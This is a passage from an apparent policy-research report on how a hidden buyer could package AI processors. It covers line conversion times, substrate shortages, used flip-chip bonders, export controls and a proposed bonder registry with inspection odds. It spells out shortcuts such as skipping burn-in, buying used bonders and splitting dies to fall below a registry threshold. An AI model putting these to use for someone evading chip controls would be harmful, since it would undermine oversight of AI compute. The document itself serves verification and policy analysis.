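| Underfill dispensing | 30 seconds to 3 minutes | 2 to 9 dispensers |
| Underfill curing | 2 hours | Oven space for about 330 packages |
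| Lid attach | 10 to 30 seconds | 1 or 2 machines |
| Burn-in | 2 to 24 hours | 330 to 3,900 sockets |
| Final test | 5 to 20 minutes | 14 to 55 test positions |

The reflow figure assumes that each boat carries eight substrates and that the boats travel at 35 cm intervals on a belt moving at 60 cm a minute. If each boat held only two substrates, the line would need two ovens. Most lines would have at least two anyway, because the die and the solder balls go through reflow at different points in the process and may need different temperature settings.

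The underfill estimate depends on die size and on whether the dispenser can work on another package while the epoxy flows. If it has to wait, a line with full-size dies could need all nine dispensers, or more. But dispensers are common machines, and a line can add them one at a time.

Burn-in and final test need by far the most equipment. With 24 hours of burn-in, 3,900 processors would be running at once. If each drew 500 watts, the plant would have to remove almost 2 megawatts of heat. Shortening burn-in to two hours would cut the number of sockets and the heat by more than nine-tenths. Final test needs less equipment than burn-in, but each position needs power, cooling and a socket made for that package.

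This is still not much equipment for a large OSAT. Even 55 test positions would be less than 1 percent of ASE's tester count, although many of those testers are for simpler chips. A small assembly house might have no tester that could handle a processor drawing several hundred watts.

At 50 percent yield, the line would need twice as much capacity for placement, reflow, underfill and lids. Test capacity would need to grow by less, because a tester can reject a completely dead package in seconds. Burn-in capacity might not need to grow at all if the plant ran a quick electrical check first.

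A buyer with low standards could skip burn-in, install the processors in a data center, and replace the ones that failed early. Final test is harder to skip because without it the buyer would solder dead packages to circuit boards, wasting the boards and their memory. But the buyer wouldn't necessarily need commercial testers. A few dozen boards with sockets, running ordinary AI software on each processor for ten minutes, would catch most of the useless processors but miss some with slight faults.

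Among the machines, the bottleneck is probably burn-in, or final test if the buyer skips burn-in. Neither step needs a rare kind of machine. The materials look like a tighter constraint, at least in the current market.

### Substrates and test capacity in 2025 and 2026

The large substrates under processors contain layers of an insulating resin film called Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), and the industry ran short of these substrates in 2026. The shortage began in the first half of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *AI客戶不只搶料、更要搶產能 ABF載板缺口看至2028* (2026). Supply was probably less tight in 2025. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* that Taiwan's three leading substrate makers were restarting their expansion, which suggests that they had enough capacity before then.

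By August, Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies were reserving ABF capacity through 2028 and pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030, according to *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026). In October, Wang expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027 and 2028 (*AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, 2026). The Taiwanese maker Unimicron had just bought a factory from Bridgestone for more than NT$10 billion (about $308 million) to add capacity.

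Part of the problem is further up the supply chain, in the glass cloth used in the core of large substrates. The best cloth expands little when heated, and Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, lists it as one of the scarcest types. Full-size dies need it most because it reduces warpage. A buyer who had to settle for ordinary cloth could probably still get substrates, but yield would be lower. Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, reports that by September the main bottleneck was shifting from materials to equipment.

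A million substrates would be enough for 0.1 percent or less of the estimated 1 to 3 billion large flipped dies packaged each year. The order would take up a larger share of substrate capacity, since a full-size die needs a bigger substrate with more layers than a PC chip does. Substrate makers don't want to depend on one customer, and Wang's October article describes them spreading capacity among AMD, Intel, Broadcom and others in case AI demand falls. A new buyer could perhaps get some of that capacity, but would be competing with very large companies that are willing to help pay for the factories.

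A converted line couldn't use substrates made for other chips, because the pads have to match the bumps on the die and the wiring has to match the processor's power and data connections. A stockpile of server-chip substrates would therefore be useless for a newly designed AI processor. Someone who had diverted dies of an existing design could use that design's substrates, if they could get those too.

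The public evidence on test capacity is less direct. ASE's lines had some slack in late 2025, but that was an average over every kind of chip. In October 2026, Nvidia said it expected its own test capacity to double from 2026 to 2027. It also prepaid King Yuan, a Taiwanese test company, $1.1 billion for facilities and equipment in the United States, according to 张 in *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍*. A customer wouldn't normally prepay that much for something it could easily rent, so high-end testing was presumably scarce, though no public figure seems to show how scarce.

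The dates in Nvidia's deals suggest that companies can expand testing faster than substrate production. The dates for Kinsus, another Taiwanese substrate maker, come from Nvidia's November announcement, which Supply Chain Market published as *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026).

| Expansion for Nvidia | Production begins | Full capacity |
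|---|---|---|
| Testing in Singapore | February 2027 | Not stated |
| Testing at King Yuan in the US | April 2027 | Not stated |
| Substrates at Unimicron | Second quarter of 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Substrates at Kinsus | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Substrates at Ibiden in Japan | First quarter of 2028 | Not stated |

King Yuan's target is about six months after the announcement, and Ibiden's is more than a year after. Some of this work may have started before Nvidia announced it, so the real lead times are probably longer. In total, Nvidia aims for two and a half times its current substrate capacity within three years. If other companies expand at a similar pace, substrates could become much easier to get around 2028, which would remove one of the obstacles to a converted line.

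### How long a conversion takes

On an FC-BGA line that already packages server processors, the engineers would treat an AI processor as one more new product.

They first order the substrate and the parts that must fit it: nozzles for the bonder, boats, lids, sockets and test boards. Meanwhile, they can practice with dummy dies, which have the same size and bumps as the real one but contain only simple wiring that shows whether each joint conducts. They run these through the oven with temperature sensors attached, adjust the oven's settings, and cut some of the packages open to inspect the joints and check the underfill for voids. Then they run trial lots with real dies. Experienced engineers matter most at this stage, because warpage, flux residue and underfill voids affect one another, and fixing one can make another worse.

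A commercial customer would then want reliability tests. Many standard tests run for 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A test of 1,000 temperature cycles, like the one Lee and colleagues ran at Samsung, takes three to six weeks at one or two cycles an hour. A lab can run several tests side by side, but preparation and failure analysis add time, and a serious failure means changing the process and starting again.

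The ranges below are rough estimates for an FC-BGA line.

| Stage | Commercial customer | Buyer with low standards |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate design and first delivery, with tooling ordered in parallel | 3 to 6 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Practice runs and oven settings | 1 to 2 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Trial lots with real dies | 1 to 2 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Reliability tests | 2 to 3 months | None |
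| Approval and increase to full speed | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Total | 8 to 16 months | About 4 to 9 months |

Qualification, counted only from the first trial lot to full production, takes up four to eight months of the commercial total. A buyer with low standards could cut that to one to two months. It couldn't do much to get substrates sooner, and in a shortage like the present one the first delivery could easily take more than six months. But if it already had suitable substrates and tooling, perhaps diverted along with the dies, it could be in production within about three months.

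Someone filling a hidden data center could reasonably skip the reliability tests. The Samsung packages still worked after 1,000 cycles, despite their cracked underfill. A commercial customer might reject that result and ask for changes, but the data center's operator could accept it. If careless packaging made 10 percent of the processors fail within a year, the operator would need to start with about 1.1 million to have a million working after that year, which would be wasteful but wouldn't stop the project.

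The buyer couldn't safely skip the practice runs, because they protect the yield and each later failure wastes a real die. The value of the dies therefore limits how much time an impatient buyer can save. With 20,000 diverted dies and no way to get more, even a reckless operator would want to spend a few extra weeks practicing on dummies.

Starting from an FC-CSP phone line would take longer because the firm would first have to buy the equipment it lacked. New machines might take three to nine months to arrive, but much of that wait would overlap with the wait for substrates. Installing the machines and teaching the staff to handle large packages might add a month or two. For a buyer with low standards, the total would then be between five months and a little over a year. Used machines could shorten the wait if working ones were available.

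Staff may be harder to find than equipment. Ten or twenty people who have packaged large processors could probably guide such a conversion. A phone-chip plant without them would have to learn by trial and error, and would probably have poor yields for months.

### Sudden changes of work at assembly companies

Assembly companies have taken on a lot of unfamiliar work at short notice before. In the second half of 2017, cryptocurrency prices soared and miners bought huge numbers of processors. SEMI reported the following year that this brought unexpected revenue to several OSATs, including major Taiwanese and Chinese ones. They packaged custom mining chips as FC-CSPs and graphics processors as FC-BGAs. China's share of the ten largest OSATs' revenue rose from slightly under 23 percent in 2016 to over 25 percent in 2017, and SEMI attributed much of the gain to mining.

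The work slowed "considerably" in the first half of 2018, so the OSATs saw demand surge and fall within about a year. SEMI expected demand for graphics processors for mining to decline further but demand for custom mining chips to recover, because a new 7-nanometer generation gave miners a reason to replace their machines.

This episode is good evidence that OSATs can absorb an unplanned burst of flip-chip work within a quarter or two. Miners are also a fair parallel for a buyer with low standards, because those who expect to replace their machines in a year or two don't need packages that last ten years.

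It is weaker evidence about converting a line. SEMI gave no volumes and described no equipment changes. The graphics processors were probably much like those OSATs already packaged for gamers, so they would have needed little or no new qualification. The custom mining chips went into small packages that existing phone-chip lines could make. Nothing in the report suggests that an OSAT converted an FC-CSP line to FC-BGA to meet the demand, and the revenue would have come too quickly for most companies to do that.

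The current AI boom should provide better cases, but most of the public ones involve new capacity. In July, Amkor announced a $1.5 billion agreement with Nvidia that includes a prepayment for expanding advanced packaging in the United States (Chip Scale Review, 2026). A second agreement in October, covering South Korea, brought the total to nearly $3 billion. 张 reports that the two companies plan to increase interposer wafer capacity in South Korea by more than 300 percent by the end of 2028. According to Supply Chain Market, SPIL is adding lines in Taiwan for bumping, interposer fabrication, assembly and testing, with the added capacity due by mid-2029.

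These projects will take roughly two to three years, even with billions of dollars from the customer. But they include making interposers, which a converted line wouldn't need to do. They probably also involve much larger volumes than a covert buyer would want, although the companies give percentages, not package counts. Their schedules are best treated as an upper limit on the time needed to set up lower-grade packaging. A published account of an OSAT moving an existing FC-BGA line from, say, network chips to AI processors would be far more informative, particularly if it gave the dates and the yield. OSATs have little reason to publish one, since to them it would be a routine change of product.

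## What happens to these machines when they are sold second-hand?

An assembly firm can buy a used bonder instead of ordering a new one and waiting for it. Sellers openly advertise used bonders, and some can place a full-size die. The best example is Besi's Datacon 2200 evo, a general-purpose machine that places dies either face up or face down. It is slower than the bonders on phone-chip lines but accepts much larger dies than many of them.

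### Who sells them

Chipmakers and assembly houses sell machines when they change products, upgrade a line or close a plant. Some sell directly, including the German chipmaker Infineon, which has a surplus website. Its *Semiconductor / Hybrid Assembly Equipment* section lists eight entries under flip-chip bonders, 13 molding presses, and dozens of machines for gluing dies or bonding wires. All eight flip-chip entries are for a model called the Esec 2007. Infineon describes most of them as die bonders, so those may place dies only face up.

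Many other sales go through intermediaries. According to SEMI's *Industry Definitions*, a broker arranges a sale for a commission without owning the machine, while a dealer may buy machines and hold them in stock. Emerald Greig, an executive at the South Korean dealer SurplusGLOBAL, wrote in SEMI's *secondary equipment market* (2021) that her company spent $65 million to $100 million a year on used equipment. It stored many machines for a year or more before moving them to a buyer. Online marketplaces such as Moov, an American company, carry other sellers' listings and offer shipping, insurance and refurbishment.

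Plant closures and clear-outs can put many machines on the market at once. Metro Atlanta CEO's *ClassOne Equipment Acquires Major Semiconductor Fab's Complete Chip Manufacturing Line for Resale* (2022) describes how a reseller bought all the equipment from a plant that bumped wafers and prepared dies, and that had used the machines in production until the sale. Auctions have also moved online. SurplusGLOBAL (2026) reported in August that it had completed several online auctions of packaging equipment in South Korea and would promote the service in Taiwan.

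Second-hand machines are sold in varying condition. Under SEMI's definitions, a refurbished machine again meets the maker's original specifications but may contain old parts. A remanufactured machine has only new parts, and a certified machine meets the maker's specifications under a contract between the maker and the seller. If a machine is sold "as is", the seller promises nothing about its performance. Some makers also resell and support their own used machines, and an older Semiconductor Digest article describes them taking a larger part in the trade.

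Sources disagree about who buys used machines. Namdar and Saénz (2024) interviewed only seven executives for *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* and concluded that the main buyers are universities and research groups, and that large companies rarely buy used machines for production. But the Korean trade newspaper ETNews (2026) reports that Chinese chip companies have long used second-hand machines to make up for limits on the supply of foreign equipment. ETNews is probably the better guide to Chinese demand. Namdar and Saénz argue convincingly, though, that standard assembly equipment resells more easily than most other chipmaking tools because it isn't tied to one product.

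### Can they place a large processor die?

In Moov's *BESI / DATACON 2200 EVO*, the seller of a 2013 machine gives its accuracy as 7 µm and its rate as 2,500 flip chips an hour. The listing says "wafers" an hour, which must be a mistake. The rate matches Besi's *Datacon 2200 evo*, which gives a standard accuracy of 10 µm, with 7 µm available on request. Besi also specifies flip-chip dies of up to 50 mm, so a full-size die fits easily.

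At a bump pitch of 130 µm, rotation is more of a concern than an error of 7 µm. Besi allows an angular error of 0.15 degrees, so the corner of a full-size die, 21 mm from the center, could be out of place by

21 mm × 0.15 × π ÷ 180 ≈ 0.055 mm,

or 55 µm. This is slightly less than half the pitch, but the movement caused by heating in the oven, up to 54 µm in the earlier example, comes on top of it. Both figures are pessimistic. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of dies would be within 0.05 degrees, which moves the corner by only 18 µm, and the molten solder would turn many of the others back toward their pads. The machine could probably place full-size dies for an ordinary substrate, but with a lower yield than a newer large-die bonder.

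Some newer or faster machines are less suitable because of their die-size limits. Besi's *Datacon 2200 evo plus* describes a more accurate version that takes flip-chip dies only up to 30 mm, and the mass-reflow machine in Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advanced* takes them only up to 20 mm. Bridge Tronic Global's *Besi / Datacon 8800 TC Die Bonder* lists a used thermocompression bonder that is accurate to 2 µm but can't take a die longer than 16 mm.

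The ASM AD8312 is also a poor candidate, because its maker, ASMPT, designed the series for lead frames, the metal frames that replace a substrate in simpler packages. EquipNet's *ASM Assembly Automation Ltd ASM AD8312 chip bonder Wire Bonder* offers a 2017 machine that is still installed in a plant in China. Only one version, the AD8312FC, does flip-chip work, and the model name in the listing doesn't include "FC". Even the AD8312FC is for packages with few connections, according to ASMPT's *AD8312FC*. The machine on sale would be no use for a processor with tens of thousands of bumps.

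| Machine offered | Year built | Accuracy | Largest die | Takes a full-size die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datacon 2200 evo | 2011 to 2023 | 10 µm (7 µm on request) | 50 mm | Yes |
| Datacon 2200 apm+ | 2004 | 10 µm | 50 mm | Yes |
| Datacon 8800 TC | Not stated | 2 µm | 16 mm | No |
| ASM AD8312 | 2017 | Not stated | Not stated | Very unlikely |
| Esec 2007 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |

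The 2200 apm+ is an older relative of the evo, and Moov's *BESI / DATACON 2200 APM+* offers a fully refurbished one. Firms buy these machines for many kinds of multi-chip product, so some must be outside FC-BGA lines. The world therefore probably has more bonders that can hold a full-size die than the 300 to 900 estimated for those lines.

A model's specification doesn't guarantee that a particular used machine can do flip-chip work. Moov also lists a 2200 evo from 2023 with many options, including a heated bond head and a changer for seven tools. Moov doesn't mention a unit for flipping dies or a fluxer for dipping them, though it lists both for a 2200 apm+ from 2004. If the newer machine lacks them, its buyer would have to add them before using it for flip-chip work.

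### Age, condition and price

The estimate of the world's fleet assumed a bonder stays in service for ten to fifteen years. The listings suggest some last longer. Bridge Tronic Global's *Besi / Datacon 8800 Chameo Flip Chip Bonder* is for a 2009 machine, and CAE Online's *Used DATACON / BESI 8800 FC #293615251 for sale* is for one from 2005. But an advertisement doesn't show that a machine works, and unwanted old machines may stay listed for years. A 2004 machine on Moov has a faulty component and is for sale only for parts. Fifteen years seems a reasonable upper limit for regular production, with a minority of machines lasting twenty.

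A machine's condition is hard to judge remotely. The seller of the 2013 evo describes it as "fully functional", but Moov lists its operating status as "Unknown". A 2017 evo in the Netherlands looks like a safer purchase. Werktuigen's *Assembling machine Datacon 2200 evo gen 3 2200 evo*, updated in August 2026, rates it as excellent and fully functional, though a serious buyer would still want to see it place dies.

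None of these bonders has a public price. Infineon's assembly page lists prices for only six entries, from €5,000 to €50,000, and none of them is a flip-chip bonder or a molding press. A new flip-chip bonder costs roughly $500,000, so my guess is that a working used one might sell for $50,000 to $250,000, depending on its age and options.

### How large is the trade?

Published totals for the used-equipment market are nearly useless for this question because they combine wafer-making and chip-packaging machines, and they disagree widely. *Global Second Hand Semiconductor Equipment Market Research Report 2025(Status and Outlook)* puts the market at $10.2 billion for 2024. For 2025, Market Research Forecast's *Buying and Selling Used Semiconductor Equipment Analysis 2025 and Forecasts 2033* (2025) puts it at $8.6 billion, and DIResearch's *Global Used Semiconductor Equipment Market Research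 Report* puts it at $4.6 billion.

Even forecasts from the same company differ. The Business Research Company's *Used Semiconductor Equipment Global Market Report 2026* forecasts a market of $10.6 billion in 2030, while its press release, *Used Semiconductor Equipment Market Report 2026* (2026), forecasts just over $2 billion for the same year.

Trade statistics don't help much either. The international customs category for chip-assembly machines also includes equipment for making lithography masks and handling wafers, and it doesn't separate used machines from new ones.

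An industry rule of thumb is more useful. Greig puts used sales at 5 to 10 percent of new sales, as do Namdar and Saénz, though neither source explains how anyone measured this. SEMI (2026) reports $135.1 billion of new equipment sales in 2025, which would imply $6.8 billion to $13.5 billion of used sales. Most of that would be wafer-making equipment. A SEMI forecast in China Money Network's *China Leads Growth Surge in Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales* (2026) puts sales of new assembly and packaging equipment at only $6.7 billion in 2026, so used sales of it would be about $340 million to $670 million.

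Flip-chip bonders make up a small part of used equipment sales. The fleet calculation's middle estimate was that firms spend $300 million a year on new bonders. If used sales equal 5 to 10 percent of that, they are worth $15 million to $30 million a year, or 60 to 600 machines at the guessed prices. As a rough check, if owners resold each of the world's 5,000 bonders once in a twelve-year life, about 420 would change hands each year. The true number is probably in the low hundreds. Most of these may not suit large dies, but a converted line would need only a few machines.

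Listings provide weaker evidence of volume. Namdar and Saénz searched nine platforms and found 1,088 used bonding tools from 2010 or later. Their category includes wire bonders and other die-attach machines, and sellers can advertise one machine on several sites. The count therefore suggests that assembly equipment is widely available, but it does not show how many flip-chip bonders are for sale.

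### What a used machine still depends on

A bonder needs spare parts throughout its life, including nozzles, motors, cameras and circuit boards. SEMI calls a machine "legacy" if its maker has stopped building it but customers still use it, and "obsolete" if the maker no longer sells parts or provides support for it. The 2200 evo is still on Besi's website, so parts should be available for now. For older models, dealers take parts from retired machines, a practice called harvesting. SurplusGLOBAL's online parts store has about 200,000 items, and the company plans to reach two million by 2030.

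Calibration is at least as important for accurate placement. Moving a machine that weighs over a ton can disturb its alignment, and worn bearings or a replaced camera can make it less accurate than its original specification. The 2023 evo comes with a calibration kit, and the thermocompression bonder comes with a kit for checking placement accuracy, but someone has to know how to use them. The maker's engineers or an independent service company can do the work, and a large assembly house may have its own staff for it.

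Software gives the maker more control, because a modern bonder runs on a built-in computer and its software license may not pass to the next owner. The *System Relocation & Transfer Policy* of ESI, which makes laser tools, requires the buyer of a used system to sign a license-transfer agreement and possibly pay a fee. Until then, ESI doesn't treat the buyer as the valid owner or provide support and upgrades. Electronic Design's *Avoiding the Traps of Software Transfer Fees* describes similar charges for used test equipment. EquipNet's terms for the AD8312 exclude any license transfer, and Infineon's *Wafer Fabrication Equipment* includes a deposition machine that Infineon will sell without its software.

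It is unclear how strictly bonder makers enforce such terms, since these examples mostly involve other kinds of equipment. The seller of the 2013 evo includes its original computer, so that machine may well start up without Besi's help. A maker's refusal to support a machine would matter most over years of production, as parts wear out and faults accumulate, and would do less to prevent a short run.

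### Export controls and the shortage of 2026

Fear of breaking American rules has already kept some used machines off the market. In March 2024, the Financial Times reported that the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix had been storing used chipmaking equipment since 2022 instead of selling it. According to Mobile World Live, three traders told the newspaper this. One source said the companies feared the machines would end up in China and cause trouble with the US government. Another said some Chinese buyers had resold equipment to Russia.

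Samsung and SK hynix confirmed little about the reported halt in used-equipment sales. Park's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China* reports that Samsung said it followed US export rules and that SK hynix declined to comment. Park added that the United States had not specifically ruled on whether companies receiving its chip subsidies could sell used machines. Park describes a halt in sales to Chinese buyers, while Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Hynix Halt Sales of Used Semiconductor Equipment... US Awareness* describes a worldwide halt.

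In 2025 the United States changed its rules on supplying equipment to Samsung's and SK Hynix's own plants in China. It withdrew waivers that had let the companies bring in equipment freely, which was expected to reduce American toolmakers' sales, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*. It then granted an annual license for 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, *U.S. approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. Neither step seems to have settled what the companies may do with machines they no longer need.

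ETNews reports that by August 2026 Samsung and SK hynix were increasingly reusing machines they would once have sold, both for older kinds of chip and for advanced packaging. Waits for new equipment had passed a year, which gave them a commercial reason to keep old machines. New plants in India and Vietnam were also adding to Chinese demand for used machines. ETNews expects the shortage to help Chinese toolmakers, since companies that can't get foreign machines may buy local ones sooner.

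This has probably not made flip-chip bonders hard to find. The reports about the Korean companies cover chipmaking equipment in general, and much of a memory maker's surplus is equipment for making wafers. The Dutch evo was still on offer in late August, and in the same month SurplusGLOBAL opened a store on WeChat to reach more buyers in China (SurplusGLOBAL, 2026). Prices have probably risen, though, and good machines may sell faster than they did a few years ago.

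### What records a sale leaves

An ordinary sale leaves records with several parties. The seller has an asset register, which can be very detailed. Infineon's entry for one machine that implants ions in wafers includes the maker's serial number, Infineon's inventory number, and the plant, floor and room in Malaysia where the machine stands. The buyer and seller both have a contract and an invoice, the carrier has shipping papers, and a customs office has a declaration if the machine crosses a border. The maker may also have a record of the new owner. SEMI's *Secondary Market*, a checklist for buyers, includes questions about machine registration, software licenses, export restrictions, service history and serial numbers.

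Different companies keep these records, and some are poor. Infineon's eight flip-chip entries include the same serial number twice, so they cover at most seven machines. EquipNet lists the AD8312 as a wire bonder that measures one inch on each side and weighs one pound. Its listed serial number, "AD8313", looks like a mistyped model number. CAE Online's text also describes the 2005 flip-chip bonder as a wire bonder. Bridge Tronic Global last confirmed its thermocompression bonder in September 2020, so the machine could be anywhere now.

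Some of the gaps come from how the trade works. Namdar and Saénz write that many traders prefer secrecy, and that descriptions of the same product change as it passes from one company to the next. Location is often missing too, and was given for only 36 of the 177 used lithography machines they found.

Owners' internal records may also be incomplete. When Moov (2024) launched software for tracking equipment, it claimed that chipmakers had limited insight into what they owned across their plants. Moov had reason to exaggerate because it was selling the software, but the claim is plausible for companies with thousands of machines in several countries. Anyone building a registry from these records would have to match them across companies and then check them against the machines.

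## Could a registry of the machines be complete enough to matter?

A registry could probably list most of the world's flip-chip bonders, but it would almost certainly miss more than a violator needs. One to three machines can package a worrying number of AI processors. If the world has 5,000 bonders, a registry that missed 0.1 percent of them would miss five.

A registry could still help, because inspectors could use it to decide which sites to visit and to notice unexplained purchases more easily. Seven of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of where AI chips are. There are far fewer bonders than chips, and they are much harder to carry away, so in some ways they would be easier to register. But unlike an AI chip, a bonder is of interest to inspectors only when someone puts an AI die in it.

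### What the registry would hold

Each entry would need the machine's maker, model, serial number, year and owner, and the building where it stands. Inspectors would also want to know its accuracy, the largest die it takes, and whether it can flip dies and dip them in flux, since two machines of the same model can differ in these respects. The entry would also list every sale, move and major repair, and the machine's eventual destruction. Someone would have to witness that, or an owner could report a machine as scrapped and sell it privately.

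No single group knows all of this, so several would have to report.

| Who reports | What they know | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Every machine they shipped, and its first buyer | Later owners |
| Owners | Where each machine is and what it does | Machines they hide or have lost track of |
| Dealers and brokers | Resales they handle | Direct sales between two companies |
| Customs offices | Machines that cross a border | Sales within a country, and mislabeled shipments |
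| Service firms | A machine's place and condition on the day of a visit | Machines that owners repair themselves |

The reports would partly check one another. If a maker's engineer repaired a bonder in Penang that its owner had registered in Suzhou, the registry's staff could ask why.

The agreement would also have to define which machines count. A registry limited to bonders that can handle dies longer than 25 mm would leave out many of the machines on phone-chip lines, and might have closer to 1,000 entries than 5,000. A designer could get around that limit by splitting a processor into smaller dies, with some loss of performance.

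A broad definition has a different problem, which is that universities and laboratories own small, hand-loaded flip-chip bonders. These would be far too slow for a million processors but could handle a few thousand. At ten dies an hour, one machine running day and night would place about 20,000 dies in 12 weeks.

### What export controls already cover

Entry 3B991 on the US list of goods that may need an export license covers miscellaneous equipment for making electronics. A 2001 version, in the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 3*, included a die bonder only if it was specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", had a stage that traveled more than 37.5 mm in each direction, and placed dies more accurately than 10 µm. The August 2026 text, in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, has the same conditions.

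Modern flip-chip bonders usually meet the conditions on travel and accuracy, but the condition about hybrid circuits probably excludes most of them. In these rules, a hybrid circuit joins a chip to other chips or components in a single unit, and a bonder for ordinary one-die packages isn't specially designed for that. Besi's Datacon 2200 evo, built for multi-chip work, might qualify with its optional accuracy of 7 µm, but its standard accuracy of 10 µm falls just short of the requirement.

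The same entry lists equipment that makes many bonds in one operation, such as tape bonders. This could cover a thermocompression bonder, but not a mass-reflow bonder, because an oven does the joining. The eCFR lists anti-terrorism as the only reason for controlling the machines the entry does cover, so an exporter needs a license for a few destinations such as North Korea, but the entry alone doesn't require one for China.

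American rules are much stricter about equipment for etching through-silicon vias, which HBM stacks and silicon interposers need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two kinds of etching machine to the list and required a license to send them to China. One kind cuts the holes for the vias, and is controlled if it removes more than 7 µm of silicon a minute, keeps the depth even to within 2 percent across the wafer, and makes holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. The other strips silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the finished vias.

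The bureau, which runs US export controls, believes the ten-to-one ratio describes vias in advanced packaging but not in older processes. The United States has therefore already restricted some packaging equipment, but only equipment for the two parts that lower-grade AI packaging doesn't use.

The 2024 rule can also apply to bonders because of who is buying them. It covers foreign-made equipment, including most of entry 3B991, bound for certain Chinese companies that the United States suspects of helping to make advanced chips. Exporters based in a group of allied countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan are largely exempt. ASMPT of Singapore might therefore need an American license to sell these companies a bonder that fits the entry, when Besi of the Netherlands wouldn't.

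One small part of the same rule works much like a registry. It lets exporters send older types of equipment to a restricted chip plant if the plant isn't making advanced chips. The exporter must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security 45 days before shipping, giving the buyer's address, the price and a description of the machine. The exporter must then report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the machine isn't making advanced chips.

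When the rule came out, only one organization qualified as a buyer. The bureau still expected about 700 filings a year: 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 yearly confirmations. A world registry of 5,000 bonders would involve around 6,000 filings a year, a manageable number, if each machine needed one confirmation and there were perhaps 1,000 sales and resales. The weakness is that the exporter vouches for its own customer.

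The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a separate American list of approved assembly firms, which covers companies but not their machines. Otherwise the rules have hardly changed. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have not been substantively updated since December 2024.

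### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon change that. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would press allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they did not do so within 150 days, the United States would extend its own controls to their exports.

The bill as introduced doesn't mention bonders. It names four kinds of equipment to control regardless of performance, including tools for making through-silicon vias. It also presumes that three entries on the control list are covered, but 3B991 isn't one of them.

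The bill might still cover bonders in another way. It applies to any chipmaking equipment that already needs a license for any destination in a "country of concern", and those countries include North Korea as well as China. Read literally, that would include the bonders in 3B991 and a great deal of other ordinary equipment. The sponsors probably did not intend this. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026) describes the target as "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries cannot build themselves, and Chinese companies already make flip-chip bonders.

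The bill's treatment of sites is more likely to matter. It would block nearly all equipment, and all servicing, for "covered facilities" in China. These include plants that produce advanced chips and plants that have ever manufactured at the direction of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. An assembly house that has packaged Huawei's chips could fall into the second group. It is less clear whether packaging alone puts a plant in the first group. The 2024 rule treats packaging, for one purpose, as part of producing a chip, and the agencies would have to decide whether to read the new law the same way. If they did, Tongfu's plant in Suzhou, which packages advanced chips, could lose access to new bonders and to the makers' engineers.

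The bill isn't law yet, but it has moved quickly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Congressional leaders have since agreed to put it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). A day later, Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the full text could appear within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The final wording may differ from the version introduced in the spring.

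The Dutch government is trying to get the bill removed from the defense package. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," its trade minister told parliament in November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The dispute is mainly about ASML, but Besi is also Dutch, and a registry of bonders would need its shipping records. The Netherlands would presumably rather agree to provide them than have Washington demand them.

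Even if the act passes and covers bonders, it wouldn't create a registry of them. Every year, the agencies would have to list the types of equipment and the facilities it covers, but not the individual machines. The act would cut off servicing for machines already installed at covered facilities, but nobody would have to declare them.

### How many machines would inspectors have to check?

Suppose that the world has 5,000 bonders, that the registry lists them all, and that a violator is misusing three. Inspectors pick machines at random and check a share *f* of the fleet. They miss any particular machine with probability 1 − *f*. For *k* misused machines,

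chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If they check 10 percent of the fleet, or 500 machines, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, they have to check about 54 percent of the fleet, or nearly 2,700 machines, because the cube of the unchecked fraction has to fall to 0.1.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a misused bonder when they check one. If they recognize it only half the time, checking 500 machines gives a 14 percent chance of detecting misuse, and checking every bonder in the world once gives an 88 percent chance.

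Inspectors can do much better by starting with the estimated 300 to 900 bonders on FC-BGA lines. The table assumes that all three misused machines are in the group that inspectors check, and that inspectors always recognize misuse.

| Group checked | Machines in the group | Chance of success from 500 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 5,000 | 27% | 2,680 |
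| FC-BGA lines, high estimate | 900 | 91% | 480 |
| FC-BGA lines, middle | 600 | 99.5% | 320 |
| FC-BGA lines, low estimate | 300 | 100% | 160 |

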